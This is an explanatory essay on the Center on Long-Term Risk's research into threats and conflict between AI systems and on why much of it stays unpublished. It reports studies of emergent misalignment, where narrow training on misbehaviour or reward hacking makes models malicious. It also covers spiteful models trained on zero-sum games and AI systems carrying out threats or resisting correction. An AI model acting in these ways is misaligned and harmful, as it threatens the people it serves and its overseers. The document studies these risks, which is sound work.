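Safe Pareto improvements are useful only if capable AI systems might otherwise fail to reach agreement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* cites a 2021 paper by Julian Stastny and colleagues to support the claim that such systems might make incompatible demands. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either can check what the other has done. The post also warns that letting AI systems inspect each other's decision procedures could make aggressive commitments more believable and therefore more tempting.

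In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. The series summarised CLR's thinking on why even very capable AI systems might fight costly conflicts and when technical work could reduce the risk. Technical work done now would add little if such systems avoided these conflicts without help. According to CLR, the series attracted little engagement, though outside researchers had liked the drafts.

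CLR then began to develop and assess specific measures. Besides surrogate goals, these included preventing AI systems from developing a preference for conflict, preventing commitment races, and writing material on cooperation for a possible manual for people who oversee AI training. It also started measuring how language models reason and behave in situations where cooperation matters. By the end of 2022, it was preparing a set of test questions for publication, along with ways to generate more automatically. For 2023, it planned an agenda for assessing the abilities models need to cooperate.

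### CLR's work in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to become better known among AI safety researchers. In its *2025 Plans*, it planned to devote most of its research effort to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and judge. It hoped to have a reputation by the end of the year as a leader in one area relevant to s-risks. In 2026, its website listed two research agendas, one on model personas and the other on safe Pareto improvements.

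Cook (2025), in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, describes CLR's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated situations. CLR researchers contributed to the original paper. They also worked on a study that produced the effect with examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In another case they worked on, the effect appeared even though the training data contained no misbehaviour. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model generalises from its training.

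This research is relevant to who might carry out a threat, though it is not about extortion. The Threatener in Clifton's game loses 2 by doing harm, which gives it a reason not to. An AI system that enjoyed hurting its opponent might not count this as a loss, and might do the harm even if the Target gave in. Cook considers malicious personas especially worrying from an s-risk perspective.

CLR has also tested whether models trained on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss, become spiteful in other settings. Hurting the opponent in these games is the same as helping oneself, so a model could easily learn to hurt others for its own sake. As of December 2025, CLR had not published this work.

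The second agenda is more closely related to threats. In 2025, CLR began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. It also studied why AI systems might not use them unprompted, and when attempts to promote them could backfire. For 2026, it planned to turn the drafts into specific requests, with advice from contacts at the companies. CLR also summarized for its collaborators earlier internal work on preventing serious mistakes involving acausal trade, including a post on how AI systems might need to be "wiser" to avoid them.

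### The style of the published work

Most of this research is abstract. Clifton illustrates conflict with payoff tables, two drivers, and two countries that dispute a territory, an example that requires no details about weapons, grievances or victims. He suggests the countries could avoid war by using a trusted simulator to estimate each side's chance of winning, then awarding the territory by a lottery with those odds. If the territory is worth 100, one country has a 60% chance of winning, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 20, the expected payoffs are 40 and 20 from fighting and 60 and 40 from the lottery.

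The specific threats in the published work are mostly ordinary, such as hostile advertisements and rumours about a restaurant. Baumann gives a harsher example, killing the people an AI system serves, but spends little of his argument on it. The technical papers rarely describe what victims would experience if an advanced AI carried out a threat, or narrate how such a conflict might unfold.

Caution could explain this, but so could the conventions of game theory. Game theorists also write this way about car crashes and price wars, because a result that holds for any pair of payoffs is more useful to them than one about a single scenario. Language-model experiments also have to use situations that current models can understand.

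CLR's vocabulary has also become more general. The 2020 preface named threats against altruistic values as a leading concern. Cook's review of 2025 says that CLR wants AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements "to prevent catastrophic conflict", and mentions neither threats nor extortion. The newer term is accurate, since the theory applies to many kinds of dispute. But a donor who read only that review would not learn that extortion was one of the problems that led to the theory.

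The Center for Reducing Suffering's invitation to its 2026 course, a page for newcomers, mentions the dangers of coercion between competing AI systems and of retaliation. It does not explain how either would work.

The group also appears to have done little technical research on the subject. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Publications* describes 28 works, including 15 on suffering-focused ethics and four general works on s-risks. None of the titles or descriptions mentions threats, extortion or coercion. Baumann wrote all four works on s-risks, including the book *Avoiding the Worst*, as well as the early posts on surrogate goals that CLR published on its blog.

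## How much threat research stays unpublished, and for what reasons?

These researchers have published only part of what they have written. Outsiders can't count the rest, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), often mention unpublished work in their annual reviews. They usually give ordinary reasons, such as a draft being unfinished or a document being for internal use. In its review of 2022, however, CLR warned that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful.

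The table sorts the main items by the reason the group gave.

| Year | Unpublished or delayed work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nine papers shared with workshop participants | None |
| 2019 | Papers that EAF had hoped to produce | Unfinished |
| 2020 | Further research on malevolence | None, though CLR planned to publish parts |
| 2021 | Game-theory models of conflict | Internal use, then briefing outsiders |
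| 2022 | Most of the conflict group's research | Unfinished; attention to s-risks judged hazardous |
| 2022 | Ideas of two other researchers | Not written up; partly for internal use; same hazard |
| 2023 | Most work on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements | None in the annual review; internal use or later publication in the trustees' report |
| 2025 | Experiments on spite in AI models | None |
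| 2025 | Much of the research on when to act against s-risks | Internal use |
| 2026 | Further work on safe Pareto improvements | Too few staff |

The reviews do not count threat research separately. Their closest category is research on conflict between AI systems, which also covers failed bargaining and other disputes that involve no threat.

### The nine papers of 2019

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) mentioned the nine papers under its research on s-risks from conflict, so some of them probably dealt with threats. EAF did not give their titles or say why they stayed internal. In its list of mistakes for the year, it wrote that it was satisfied with its internal drafts but had fallen short of its goals for written output "for publication, or at least for sharing with peers".

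A shortage of finished papers is a more likely explanation than fear of publicity, which could have kept papers off the internet but would not have stopped EAF from sending them to trusted colleagues. EAF had a team of six and no lead researcher, and it had just moved from Berlin to London. It was also still raising money from professional poker players and passing on donations to other charities.

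### Why the agenda left out non-technical work on threats

The same review lists nine kinds of work that EAF considered very important but had left out of its research agenda, including "nontechnical work on strategic threats". EAF explained that these topics did not fit the agenda's scope, and it did not mention any danger in studying them.

This reason is believable because the rest of the list includes metaethics, population ethics, genetic enhancement, the governance of digital minds and conflict between great powers, which have no single hazard in common. EAF called its topics a menu for researchers to choose from, and it was looking for new staff and planning more grants. An organisation that wanted people to leave a subject alone would be unlikely to advertise it this way. Malevolence was also on the list, and within months Althaus and Baumann published a post about it that won a prize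 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

But non-technical work on threats would have fit the agenda. EAF described it as drawing on political science and philosophy as well as computer science and economics, and it proposed case studies of ransomware and hostage-taking. EAF also considered publishing a second overview of research questions, on broad strategy and on s-risks from causes other than AI conflict. That overview could have covered several of the missing topics, but probably not threats between AI systems.

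These are weak hints, and nothing in the review contradicts the stated reason. A topic can also go unpublished because nobody chooses to work on it. EAF expected its researchers' ideas and motivation to decide most of what it published, and expected to cover only a small portion of its listed topics. In 2021, Stefan Torges published a CLR blog article on coordination challenges in preventing AI conflict, so the group made at least some of its non-technical work in the wider area public.

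### Internal progress in 2020 and 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes the year's successes as mostly greater capacity and internal research progress, with less public dissemination. CLR hired six people for its research team that year. Five of the ten entries on its list of public research concern bargaining, commitment or games between AI systems. One of these, by Anni Leskelä, covers commitment and credibility, which determine whether a target believes a threat.

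CLR had also done more work on malevolence, but it planned to publish only parts of it and did not explain why. Some of its researchers were exploring how AI systems might come to prefer creating suffering, and CLR planned a public post to introduce the idea.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published more the next year. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists twelve research reports by staff. Judging by their titles, four are about conflict or multi-agent systems, and most of the others are about forecasting. CLR had also built game-theory models of different conflict scenarios, which it wanted to use to set its own priorities and to explain conflict to newcomers, outside researchers and people at AI companies. The models had already led to some useful conversations. Work on malevolence went more slowly than planned because a key staff member was ill for most of the year.

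In 2021 CLR's staff also discussed at length whether trying to shape the far future could do great unintended harm. CLR concluded that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or too uncertain to carry out yet. This worry is broader than information hazards, but it may also have led CLR to publish less, since a group has less reason to promote a measure when it is unsure the measure would help.

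### Two explanations in 2022

The clearest statement about quantity comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*. CLR wrote that a "significant majority" of its conflict group's research that year had not reached its target audiences, mainly people working on AI safety and the long-term future.

In the main text, CLR said that much of this research, on measures such as surrogate goals and on tests for language models, was still in progress. Its researchers planned to summarize the results for selected outsiders and, in some cases, to post them online or submit them to academic venues, so CLR expected some of the work to stay off the public internet even when finished.

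CLR's warning about drawing attention to s-risks is in a footnote that it attached twice to its account of research progress, once for the conflict group and once for its other researchers. In the second group, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo had been working largely on "Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds", the idea that acting on other agents' values makes it more likely that agents elsewhere in the universe will act on ours, so the group's unpublished ideas were not mainly about threats. CLR said some of this work was for internal use, but also admitted that it had been less successful than it wanted at getting the work to readers. It listed one of Kokotajlo's private documents as forthcoming.

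Colleagues had not seen most of the results because the work was unfinished, and researchers might share finished results only with chosen readers for fear of drawing attention. Both reasons can apply to the same draft, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the unpublished work of 2022 was due to each.

The footnote, which does not mention threats, is CLR's explanation as an organisation. Individual researchers may have had other reasons.

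### The backlog from 2023 onwards

In 2023, CLR worked on two subjects closely related to threats: commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit first, and safe Pareto improvements. Clifton, then executive director, wrote in his review of the year that most of this work was "non-public". He didn't say why, but danger is a plausible reason, because he had warned in his research agenda that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective.

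His plans suggest a backlog instead. He wrote that CLR had accumulated a lot of "research debt", meaning results it had not yet turned into something other people could use. Its priority for at least the first half of 2024 was to produce work it could share. That plan would have made little sense if CLR had considered all this research too dangerous for outsiders, though preparing it might have included removing sensitive parts. At least one paper that Clifton had called forthcoming, on players who submit computer programs to act for them, appeared in 2024.

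The charity's trustees gave a slightly different account of the same year in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). They wrote that CLR had shared some internal documents with individual outside researchers but had not yet shared other work, which it would use to guide later research, publish in future, or both. Their list of key risks covers uncertainty about which research to pursue, loss of staff and loss of funding. It does not mention information hazards, but it lists dangers to the charity's work, not dangers the work might create.

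CLR's manual for people who oversee advanced AI systems shows how slowly a project could move. CLR was already writing material for it in 2022. At the end of 2023, Clifton thought the group knew enough to write basic recommendations, such as using safe Pareto improvements and leaving difficult bargaining decisions to wiser successors. He planned to draft them within a few months and get plenty of advice from outside researchers.

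Two years later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reported that CLR had written summaries for collaborators who study acausal trade, covering its earlier work on the manual. It did not say why the manual had taken so long. Clifton had stepped down in January 2025, and the research director who took over left in August, which may partly explain the delay. Keeping the manual secret permanently would defeat its purpose, since the people who oversee AI systems have to read it, although CLR could give it to them privately.

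It is harder to tell why much of the research on when to act against s-risks is unpublished. In 2025, alongside its language-model experiments, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) continued a smaller programme called "strategic readiness", which studies when an attempt to reduce s-risks would help and when it might make things worse. At the end of the year, CLR wrote that much of this research remained private and had mainly supported its other two programmes. It published a memo summarising one part, on what makes a measure robust. A list of ways in which defences fail could help an attacker, so CLR might have had reasons to keep such work private even if nobody inside needed it, but it did not say this.

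In 2026, more of the work on threats became public. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that CLR published a new research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April. CLR then posted a short report on whether language models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. It said very limited capacity was holding this research back and that it was looking for more people. One of that summer's eight research fellows was working on safe Pareto improvements, compared with six on model personas.

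Some unpublished work later appeared, so it had only been delayed. This is weaker evidence about the work that remains private, because CLR would be least likely to publish a paper it considered really dangerous and would have good reason not to announce its subject. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether there are several such papers or none. They also cannot estimate the amount of unpublished work from CLR's own descriptions, because "much" and "most" could refer to pages, projects or hours of work.

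### Who saw the unpublished work

Some extinction-focused researchers had access to work that the public did not. In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation ran three workshops on s-risks from AI:

- In March, junior researchers met for two days in Berlin.
- In May, 21 AI safety and strategy researchers met near San Francisco for two and a half days. Besides DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, their institutions included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
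- In November, a mixture of junior and more experienced researchers met for three days near London.

EAF called the Berlin and London events "S-risk research workshop" but titled the May workshop "Preventing disvalue from AI", perhaps to suit guests who did not already focus on s-risks. The guests rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated, on average, that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

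EAF shared its nine internal papers with workshop participants but did not say which papers went to which workshop, so the researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI may have read all nine or only a few. They did spend more than two days discussing the subject with the people who had written about it. EAF also sent a research newsletter to about 70 researchers that year and ran a private online discussion space.

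The pandemic prevented CLR from holding workshops in 2020, so its staff instead gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, two research centres at Oxford, one at Cambridge, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2022, CLR's researchers discussed some of Cooper and Kokotajlo's unpublished topics with people at Open Philanthropy and MIRI. Kokotajlo moved to OpenAI that year and continued some joint projects with CLR. In February 2026, outsiders attended a CLR workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. They recommended clarifying the concepts further and testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and CLR used their advice in the agenda it published two months later.

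Not everyone who had these contacts thought highly of the work. For its 2022 fundraiser, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collected testimonials from people it said knew its work well. Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy wrote that he had learnt a lot from its research. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that somebody was trying to prevent fates worse than the destruction of civilisation. But he had seen CLR make only small amounts of progress, and thought it spent effort on obvious dead ends. CLR chose these testimonials to attract donors, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but they show that senior people at extinction-focused organisations knew enough about CLR's work to judge it.

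Access to unpublished research depended on personal contact. A researcher at OpenAI might have heard a talk or received a draft, while a student with no connections would have had only the published papers.

### What the caution costs

CLR communicated carefully about s-risks, which limited its outreach tools, and in 2022 it described its community's growth as modest. Its staff spoke to people individually instead of relying on wide publicity, holding more than 70 calls and meetings in 2021 and more than 150 in 2022. They thought perhaps five to ten of the people they had contact with in 2022 might become really valuable members of the community. That is about one for every 15 to 30 people, which is a lot of staff time for a small organisation.

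Staffing problems, as well as caution, held back CLR's community building. In 2022, CLR lacked the staff to run more events and provide more resources for its community. In 2023, Clifton blamed slow progress on the departure of the staff responsible and on uncertain funding, which delayed hiring a replacement. Further departures reduced this work again in 2024 and 2025. CLR has not estimated how much faster its community would have grown if it had communicated more freely.

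Holding back research also makes CLR harder to judge. In the same footnote of its 2022 review, CLR acknowledged that the unpublished work made it difficult to give the public a coherent and informative account of its progress. At the time, CLR had just cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, its staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, and it was asking donors for at least $750,000. Anyone without access to the private documents had to rely on a short list of publications, CLR's self-assessment and the testimonials.

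Privately circulated research does not get the same checks as openly published work. The Center on Long-Term Risk admitted that in 2021 it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, especially by outside peers. It blamed a lack of capacity and its unusual priorities, which made suitable reviewers hard to find. By 2022 it was getting some feedback by submitting papers to journals and conferences and sending drafts to relevant researchers.

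The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since tried recruiting more publicly. It advertised a four-week online course for August 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, a defence against threats. Applicants did not need to know CLR's research already, and CLR planned to use the course to find new staff. It presented the subject as a way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, so it could invite newcomers to work on it without first asking them to think about astronomical suffering.

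## Does holding back threat research make the two fields look more alike than they are?

Holding back threat research can make the two fields look more alike than they are only if they study different things and the suffering-focused groups hold back more of their distinctive work than of the work they share with extinction-focused groups. If they hold back mainly shared work, their publications will look less like extinction-focused research than their actual work does.

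### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a suffering-focused group spends 40% of its effort on general alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), 30% on cooperation between AI systems and 30% on threats, while an extinction-focused group spends 80% on general alignment, 20% on cooperation and nothing on threats. We can measure how much their work overlaps by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each topic, which gives 0.40 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.60. This measure ranges from 0, for groups with no topic in common, to 1, for groups with identical shares.

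If both groups publish everything, a reader who counts papers will also get an overlap of 0.60. Suppose instead that the suffering-focused group has written 100 papers, 30 of them on threats, and withholds 24 of those. It publishes 76 papers, of which 40 (53%) are on general alignment, 30 (39%) on cooperation and 6 (8%) on threats. The overlap in published work rises to 0.73, although neither group has changed what it studies.

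Other choices about what to withhold give different results.

| Suffering-focused group withholds | Extinction-focused group withholds | Published overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.60 |
| Four fifths of its threat research | Nothing | 0.73 |
| All of its threat research | Nothing | 0.77 |
| The same fraction of every topic | Nothing | 0.60 |
| Half of its general alignment research | Nothing | 0.45 |
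| Nothing | Half of its general alignment research | 0.70 |
| Four fifths of its threat research | Half of its general alignment research | 0.86 |
| Half of its general alignment research | Half of its general alignment research | 0.58 |

Even if the suffering-focused group publishes nothing on threats, the published overlap reaches only 0.77, because the two groups still divide the rest of their effort differently. Withholding has a smaller effect for a group that does less threat research. If the group spent 50% of its effort on general alignment, 40% on cooperation and 10% on threats, the true overlap would be 0.70, and withholding all the threat research would raise the published overlap only to 0.76.

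Extinction-focused groups such as MIRI also keep work private, which can make the two fields look more alike by as much as withholding threat research does. When the extinction-focused group withholds half of its alignment research, a larger share of what it publishes is about cooperation, so its published work looks more like the suffering-focused group's. A reader who saw an overlap of 0.86 and attributed the whole increase to secrecy about threats would overestimate the effect of that secrecy by about a factor of two, because it alone would have raised the overlap by only 0.13.

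The result also depends on how finely the reader sorts the papers. A reader who files everything under "AI safety" will think the two groups are identical, whatever they withhold. If the suffering-focused group publishes its threat research but calls it cooperation research, the label hides why the group does the research, but the overlap stays at 0.60 because the extinction-focused group still does far less research under that heading.

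### Choosing topics that both sides value

Publications can also look alike for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as similar technical goals. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) posted the preface to Clifton's research agenda on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether focusing on s-risks leads to meaningfully different technical goals, and did not get that impression from the agenda's six headings. The commenter could more easily imagine a difference in AI governance. Cooperation is easiest when nobody has a reason to exclude others from a coalition, but people with particular ethical views might want to exclude, for instance, an AI developer who hoped to expand factory farming into space.

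Clifton, speaking only for himself, replied that a focus on s-risks definitely changes which parts of AI safety a researcher should prioritize. He said it might also make some dangers of alignment work more noticeable, such as a "near miss", in which an attempt to give an AI human values goes slightly wrong with terrible results. But in the agenda and in his own research at the time, he had tried to choose directions that were especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people in the field with other concerns.

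This is direct evidence that some of the similarity is deliberate and real. A researcher who starts with topics that both sides value has less distinctive work to withhold. Fear of helping threateners could also influence that choice by leading a researcher to avoid a sensitive topic altogether. Caution would then make the two fields more alike without hiding a difference between them, because the distinctive research would not exist.

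Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, did not think the topics were equally good for both sides. He thought the agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh extinction. He reasoned that an AI that does not care about people would have no particular use for their suffering, and that there is little reason to expect an AI that hates them. That leaves conflict and carried-out threats as the most plausible ways for an AI to deliberately cause suffering on a vast scale. For people who consider s-risks worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly so, he expected other technical research to do more good, because he thought an AI that does not care about people was more likely and easier to prevent by technical means.

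Another commenter pointed out that parts of the agenda would also help with indifferent AI. For example, many safety proposals rely on people to supervise an AI system, so it is useful to know when supervisors will believe the system's promises. Shah still would not have recommended working on those parts for that purpose, but he revised his comment to say that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research. A second contributor to his newsletter worried more about AI systems that behave badly in unfamiliar situations and resist correction, but was still excited about work on cooperation because it seemed useful under most value systems.

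The exchange shows that a topic can be valuable to both fields without being a priority for both. Shah could tell from the published agenda alone that it reflected unusual priorities, even though its topics had wide appeal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* later made a stronger claim about that appeal, describing making powerful AI systems more cooperative as valuable for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future. It cites two research agendas with other motives as examples. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding choices support this to some extent. Its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives high priority to measuring how inclined AI systems are to cooperate or to get into conflicts. It mentions punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one setting and cause conflict in another. The foundation's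 aims are much broader than preventing s-risks, but it has shared staff with CLR, so its interest in the subject is not fully independent evidence.

### Describing the work in neutral terms

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) often describes its research in terms that appeal to people with different values. Its public agenda of April 2026, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, opens with CLR's interest in preventing "catastrophic cooperation failures between powerful AIs". A reader who had never heard of s-risks could agree that this matters.

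The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took a similar approach with donors in 2022. It offered them separate reasons to give, including preventing s-risks, preventing conflict between AI systems, understanding acausal interactions and supporting general research on the long-term future. Any one of these could persuade a donor on its own. CLR also told donors that its conflict research would be useful in any future with several powerful AI systems, not just for preventing s-risks.

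An earlier change of definition had also narrowed the gap. In the same comments where Clifton explained his choice of topics, the questioner was confused by the early definition, which covers any event that would cause far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. If people settled many planets, as science fiction writers of the 1950s imagined, and life on each was much like life on Earth today, the total suffering would be vast because there would be so many planets. The questioner was not convinced that such a future would be unacceptable, but could see how someone who thinks life on Earth is bad enough might find it so.

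Clifton answered that the definition was under review, and the organisation later replaced it in the preface with the one that compares an event with expected future suffering. Under the new definition, a large and fairly ordinary future is not automatically an s-risk. Extinction-focused readers who hope for such a future can therefore support preventing s-risks without feeling they are working against their own goals.

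Neutral wording can mislead readers about why a group does its research, even if the group publishes every result. Withholding is different because even a careful reader can't find a paper the group has kept private, while a reader who sees through neutral wording can still find the research.

### Studying the same machines

The two fields may also be moving closer because both want to influence the same technology. For example, anyone who wants to keep an AI from becoming spiteful needs to know what kind of training produces spite, whether they fear that a spiteful AI would kill people or make them suffer.

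A former CLR researcher has argued that alignment researchers are often better placed to find practical ways to prevent s-risks than the people who first worked on them. Many of those people came to the subject through their moral views and knew less about how advanced AI works. On this argument, suffering-focused groups should learn alignment researchers' methods and recruit from the same pool, which would make the two fields' work actually more similar, as well as similar in appearance.

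The two fields still differ. A researcher who expects alignment to fail can still try to reduce s-risks by influencing what kind of misaligned AI people build. An AI with nothing to lose, for example, may bargain more recklessly than one that already has much of what it wants. Someone concerned only with extinction would have less reason to care about this difference if both AIs would kill everyone.

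Another explanation is that researchers study whatever they can experiment on. Clifton's agenda suggested testing ideas about cooperation on AI agents that learn by trial and error in simple games. By 2022, CLR was working with language models. In its review of that year, CLR reasoned that anyone who wants to influence advanced AI should experiment with existing AI.

Other AI safety researchers had made the same general argument for experimenting on current models. Once both fields study language models, their papers will have similar methods, data and vocabulary, even if the work in one is meant to prevent extinction and in the other to prevent threats from being carried out. But this explanation does not cover work on subjects that are hard to test on current models, such as acausal trade. That work will probably stay theoretical and continue to look unusual.

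### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about activities that a list of publications does not show.

| Explanation | Internal papers | Former staff | Private workshops | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding of threat research | Much more about threats than public papers | Worked on threats but have little public work to show for it | Far more about threats than public papers | Pay for threat research that never appears |
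| Deliberate choice of shared topics | Cover the same topics as public papers | Continue with related topics elsewhere | Cover topics useful to both sides | Support work that other funders also value |
| Neutral wording | Report similar research but discuss suffering more openly | Describe the same work differently to new employers | Have titles that suit the guests | Have neutral descriptions |
| Shared need to understand AI training | Include a lot of technical work on AI training | Move easily to other AI safety groups | Rely on guests' technical knowledge | Go to people with technical skills |
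| Availability of language models | Move from theory to experiments as models improve | Make the same move | Discuss more experiments over time | Pay for more experiments over time |

The internal papers would be the best test, but outsiders mostly have to rely on CLR's descriptions of them. Those descriptions do not suggest a separate secret programme. CLR also publishes on the subjects it has named, such as surrogate goals, commitment races and tests for language models. This overlap fits the idea that CLR chose shared topics and, for the language-model tests, also that researchers study whatever they can experiment on. The overlap is weaker evidence against withholding, because a group that considered a paper very dangerous might not reveal its subject.

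In at least one case, unpublished work made CLR's research look less like other AI safety research than it was. Some outsiders had described its scope as foundational game theory. A researcher who worked at CLR accepted that its public writing could give that impression, but said that much of its recent work on cooperation started from more ordinary assumptions about how AI would develop, and that much of this work was not yet public. The outsiders changed their description, and some of the missing work later appeared. In the illustration, this is like withholding general alignment research, which lowers the overlap from 0.60 to 0.45. The researcher had a reason to make CLR look more relevant, but the correction is specific and shows that unpublished work can also make the two fields look less alike than they are.

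CLR's staffing is also informative, because it does not depend on what the group later decides to publish. In the summer of 2026, most of its research fellows worked on model personas, the characters that language models adopt. If withheld threat research were the main reason the two fields look alike, we would expect more fellows to work on threats. However, CLR may give fellows safer projects than it gives permanent staff, partly because junior researchers benefit from publishing.

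Workshop guests had more access than the public. The Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's predecessor, reported that its three workshops in 2019 improved its priorities and helped it develop Clifton's agenda. The agenda is public, so at least some of what the workshops contributed reached outsiders, though it is unclear how much of that concerned threats. The workshops also led several researchers to become more involved in work relevant to s-risks, which would have been less likely if they had seen nothing new in the subject. The neutral title of the San Francisco event does not show whether its sessions covered threats.

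The careers of former staff mostly show that skills transfer easily between the two fields. In its 2022 review, CLR told donors that its summer research fellowship had helped junior researchers move to groups including the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research, which both work on AI safety. Others went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. But CLR was choosing successes that would appeal to donors, and the list does not show what the fellows had studied at CLR.

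Daniel Kokotajlo's move to OpenAI is better documented. In a testimonial for CLR, he said he joined OpenAI's governance team because he had mostly been forecasting AI progress, which benefits from being inside an AI laboratory. He considered cooperation between AI systems and the prevention of s-risks high priorities on almost any ethical view, which supports Clifton's account of shared topics. But he thought CLR's work on them was better than anything at MIRI or Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the organisations had different specialities even where their interests overlapped.

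Grant records do not help much in choosing between the explanations. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation made six grants through its fund, worth $221,306 in total. Another $600,000 went unspent, partly because the foundation could not fill a post for evaluating applications. These totals do not show how much went to work on threats. But the unfilled post suggests that even a funder with money for s-risk research can lack the staff to run the programme, so a small number of visible projects need not mean that others are secret.

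The best-supported explanation is that researchers deliberately chose topics the two fields share. Clifton described making that choice, and the topics of CLR's known unpublished work fit it. The move to language models explains much of the more recent similarity. CLR had been cautious about s-risks for years before model personas became one of its main subjects, so caution alone would not explain why the resemblance grew when it did. There may still be withheld papers on threats, but the public record can be explained without assuming many of them.

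### What CLR says openly about its differences

CLR has been open about how it differs from ordinary AI safety groups. In its 2022 review, it described its work as "fairly different from other work in AI alignment" and pointed readers to published posts for an explanation. It considered itself part of AI safety, but thought that whether it also belonged to alignment depended on how broadly the word was defined.

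CLR's staff know what is in its private files, so their belief that the work is different is good evidence that it is. But they told donors about the difference and explained it in public posts. This weakens the claim that the difference is hidden, because readers can learn of CLR's unusual focus without seeing the private research.

CLR is also open about its priorities in the same fundraising appeal. One reason it gives for supporting its work is that a donor may not expect the future to be good enough to justify prioritising preventing extinction over improving the quality of the future. This states the main disagreement between the two fields quite directly, though without a long argument about suffering. CLR also presents itself as one of the few organisations that address s-risks directly, which would be strange to emphasise if it wanted donors to think its work was much like everyone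 else's.

CLR's public research documents also mention deliberate harm. According to its preface, Clifton's agenda aims partly to improve understanding of how to reduce the dangers of threats. CLR's post on multi-agent systems says that some of the largest s-risks, on average, involve an agent deliberately causing great suffering, and it says in the same short passage that cooperative AI is valuable for everybody. CLR can therefore appeal to people with other values without hiding what worries it most.

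Informed outsiders have noticed the difference. Soares wrote in his testimonial that nobody else was even trying to do CLR's job, though he may have known more about its private work than an ordinary reader. Shah, however, relied on a public summary of the agenda and reached a similar conclusion about what made it distinctive.

A casual reader could still get the wrong impression. Someone who finds only a paper on how narrow training makes a language model malicious would have no reason to connect it with extortion or with suffering on an enormous scale. But a shortage of published threat research is not the main cause, because the same reader would also be unaware of Clifton's agenda, which began to appear on LessWrong in December 2019.

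### When secrecy makes the field look stranger

When people know that a group withholds research, they often guess what the research contains, and strange examples are easier to remember than ordinary ones. Roko's basilisk is the best-known idea about AI blackmail, so a reader who has heard of it and then learns that researchers keep work on AI threats private may imagine that this work is mostly about acausal blackmail.

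Suppose the suffering-focused group in the illustration publishes half of its work on every topic. The published shares are still 40%, 30% and 30%, so a reader who assumes that the hidden half has the same shares will correctly estimate an overlap of 0.60. A reader who assumes that all the hidden work is about threats will instead estimate shares of 20% on general alignment, 15% on cooperation and 65% on threats, which lowers the estimated overlap to 0.35. This error comes entirely from the reader's assumption, because the published shares match those of the group's full body of work.

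The guess would be wrong about at least part of CLR's private work. Its staff have described unpublished experiments on language models and unfinished drafts on bargaining, neither of which much resembles the basilisk. CLR does study acausal interactions, but one important part of that research concerns whether agents should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do, which has little to do with punishment. The basilisk also began on a forum founded by an extinction-focused researcher, so it is odd to treat it as typical of suffering-focused research.

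Nobody seems to have measured how common this mistake is, but RationalWiki's mistake about LessWrong users and the basilisk shows how it can happen. A reader's impression probably depends a lot on what they read first. Someone who starts with CLR's recent papers may think CLR is an ordinary AI safety group, while someone who starts with the basilisk may think CLR is much stranger than it is. Holding back threat research can contribute to both errors.

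### Similar topics, different recommendations

Two groups can study exactly the same topics and still disagree about what anyone should do. Suppose a joint study by the two groups found that a new way of training AI would lower the risk of human extinction from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of a severe s-risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. The extinction-focused group would probably recommend the method, while the suffering-focused group would oppose it if the group considered the s-risk more than 20 times as bad as extinction.

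Real disagreements of this kind could arise over alignment itself. An AI with goals unrelated to human life might kill everyone but have little reason to create suffering, whereas an AI with almost human values might create many conscious beings and treat them badly. In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, one writer accepts that unrelated goals might be better for avoiding s-risks, but considers that outcome unlikely for the kind of AI he expects. If the choice is between successful alignment and a near miss, he thinks success is better for preventing both s-risks and extinction. He adds that other kinds of AI might have more or less random goals, so the disagreement depends partly on how developers build advanced AI.

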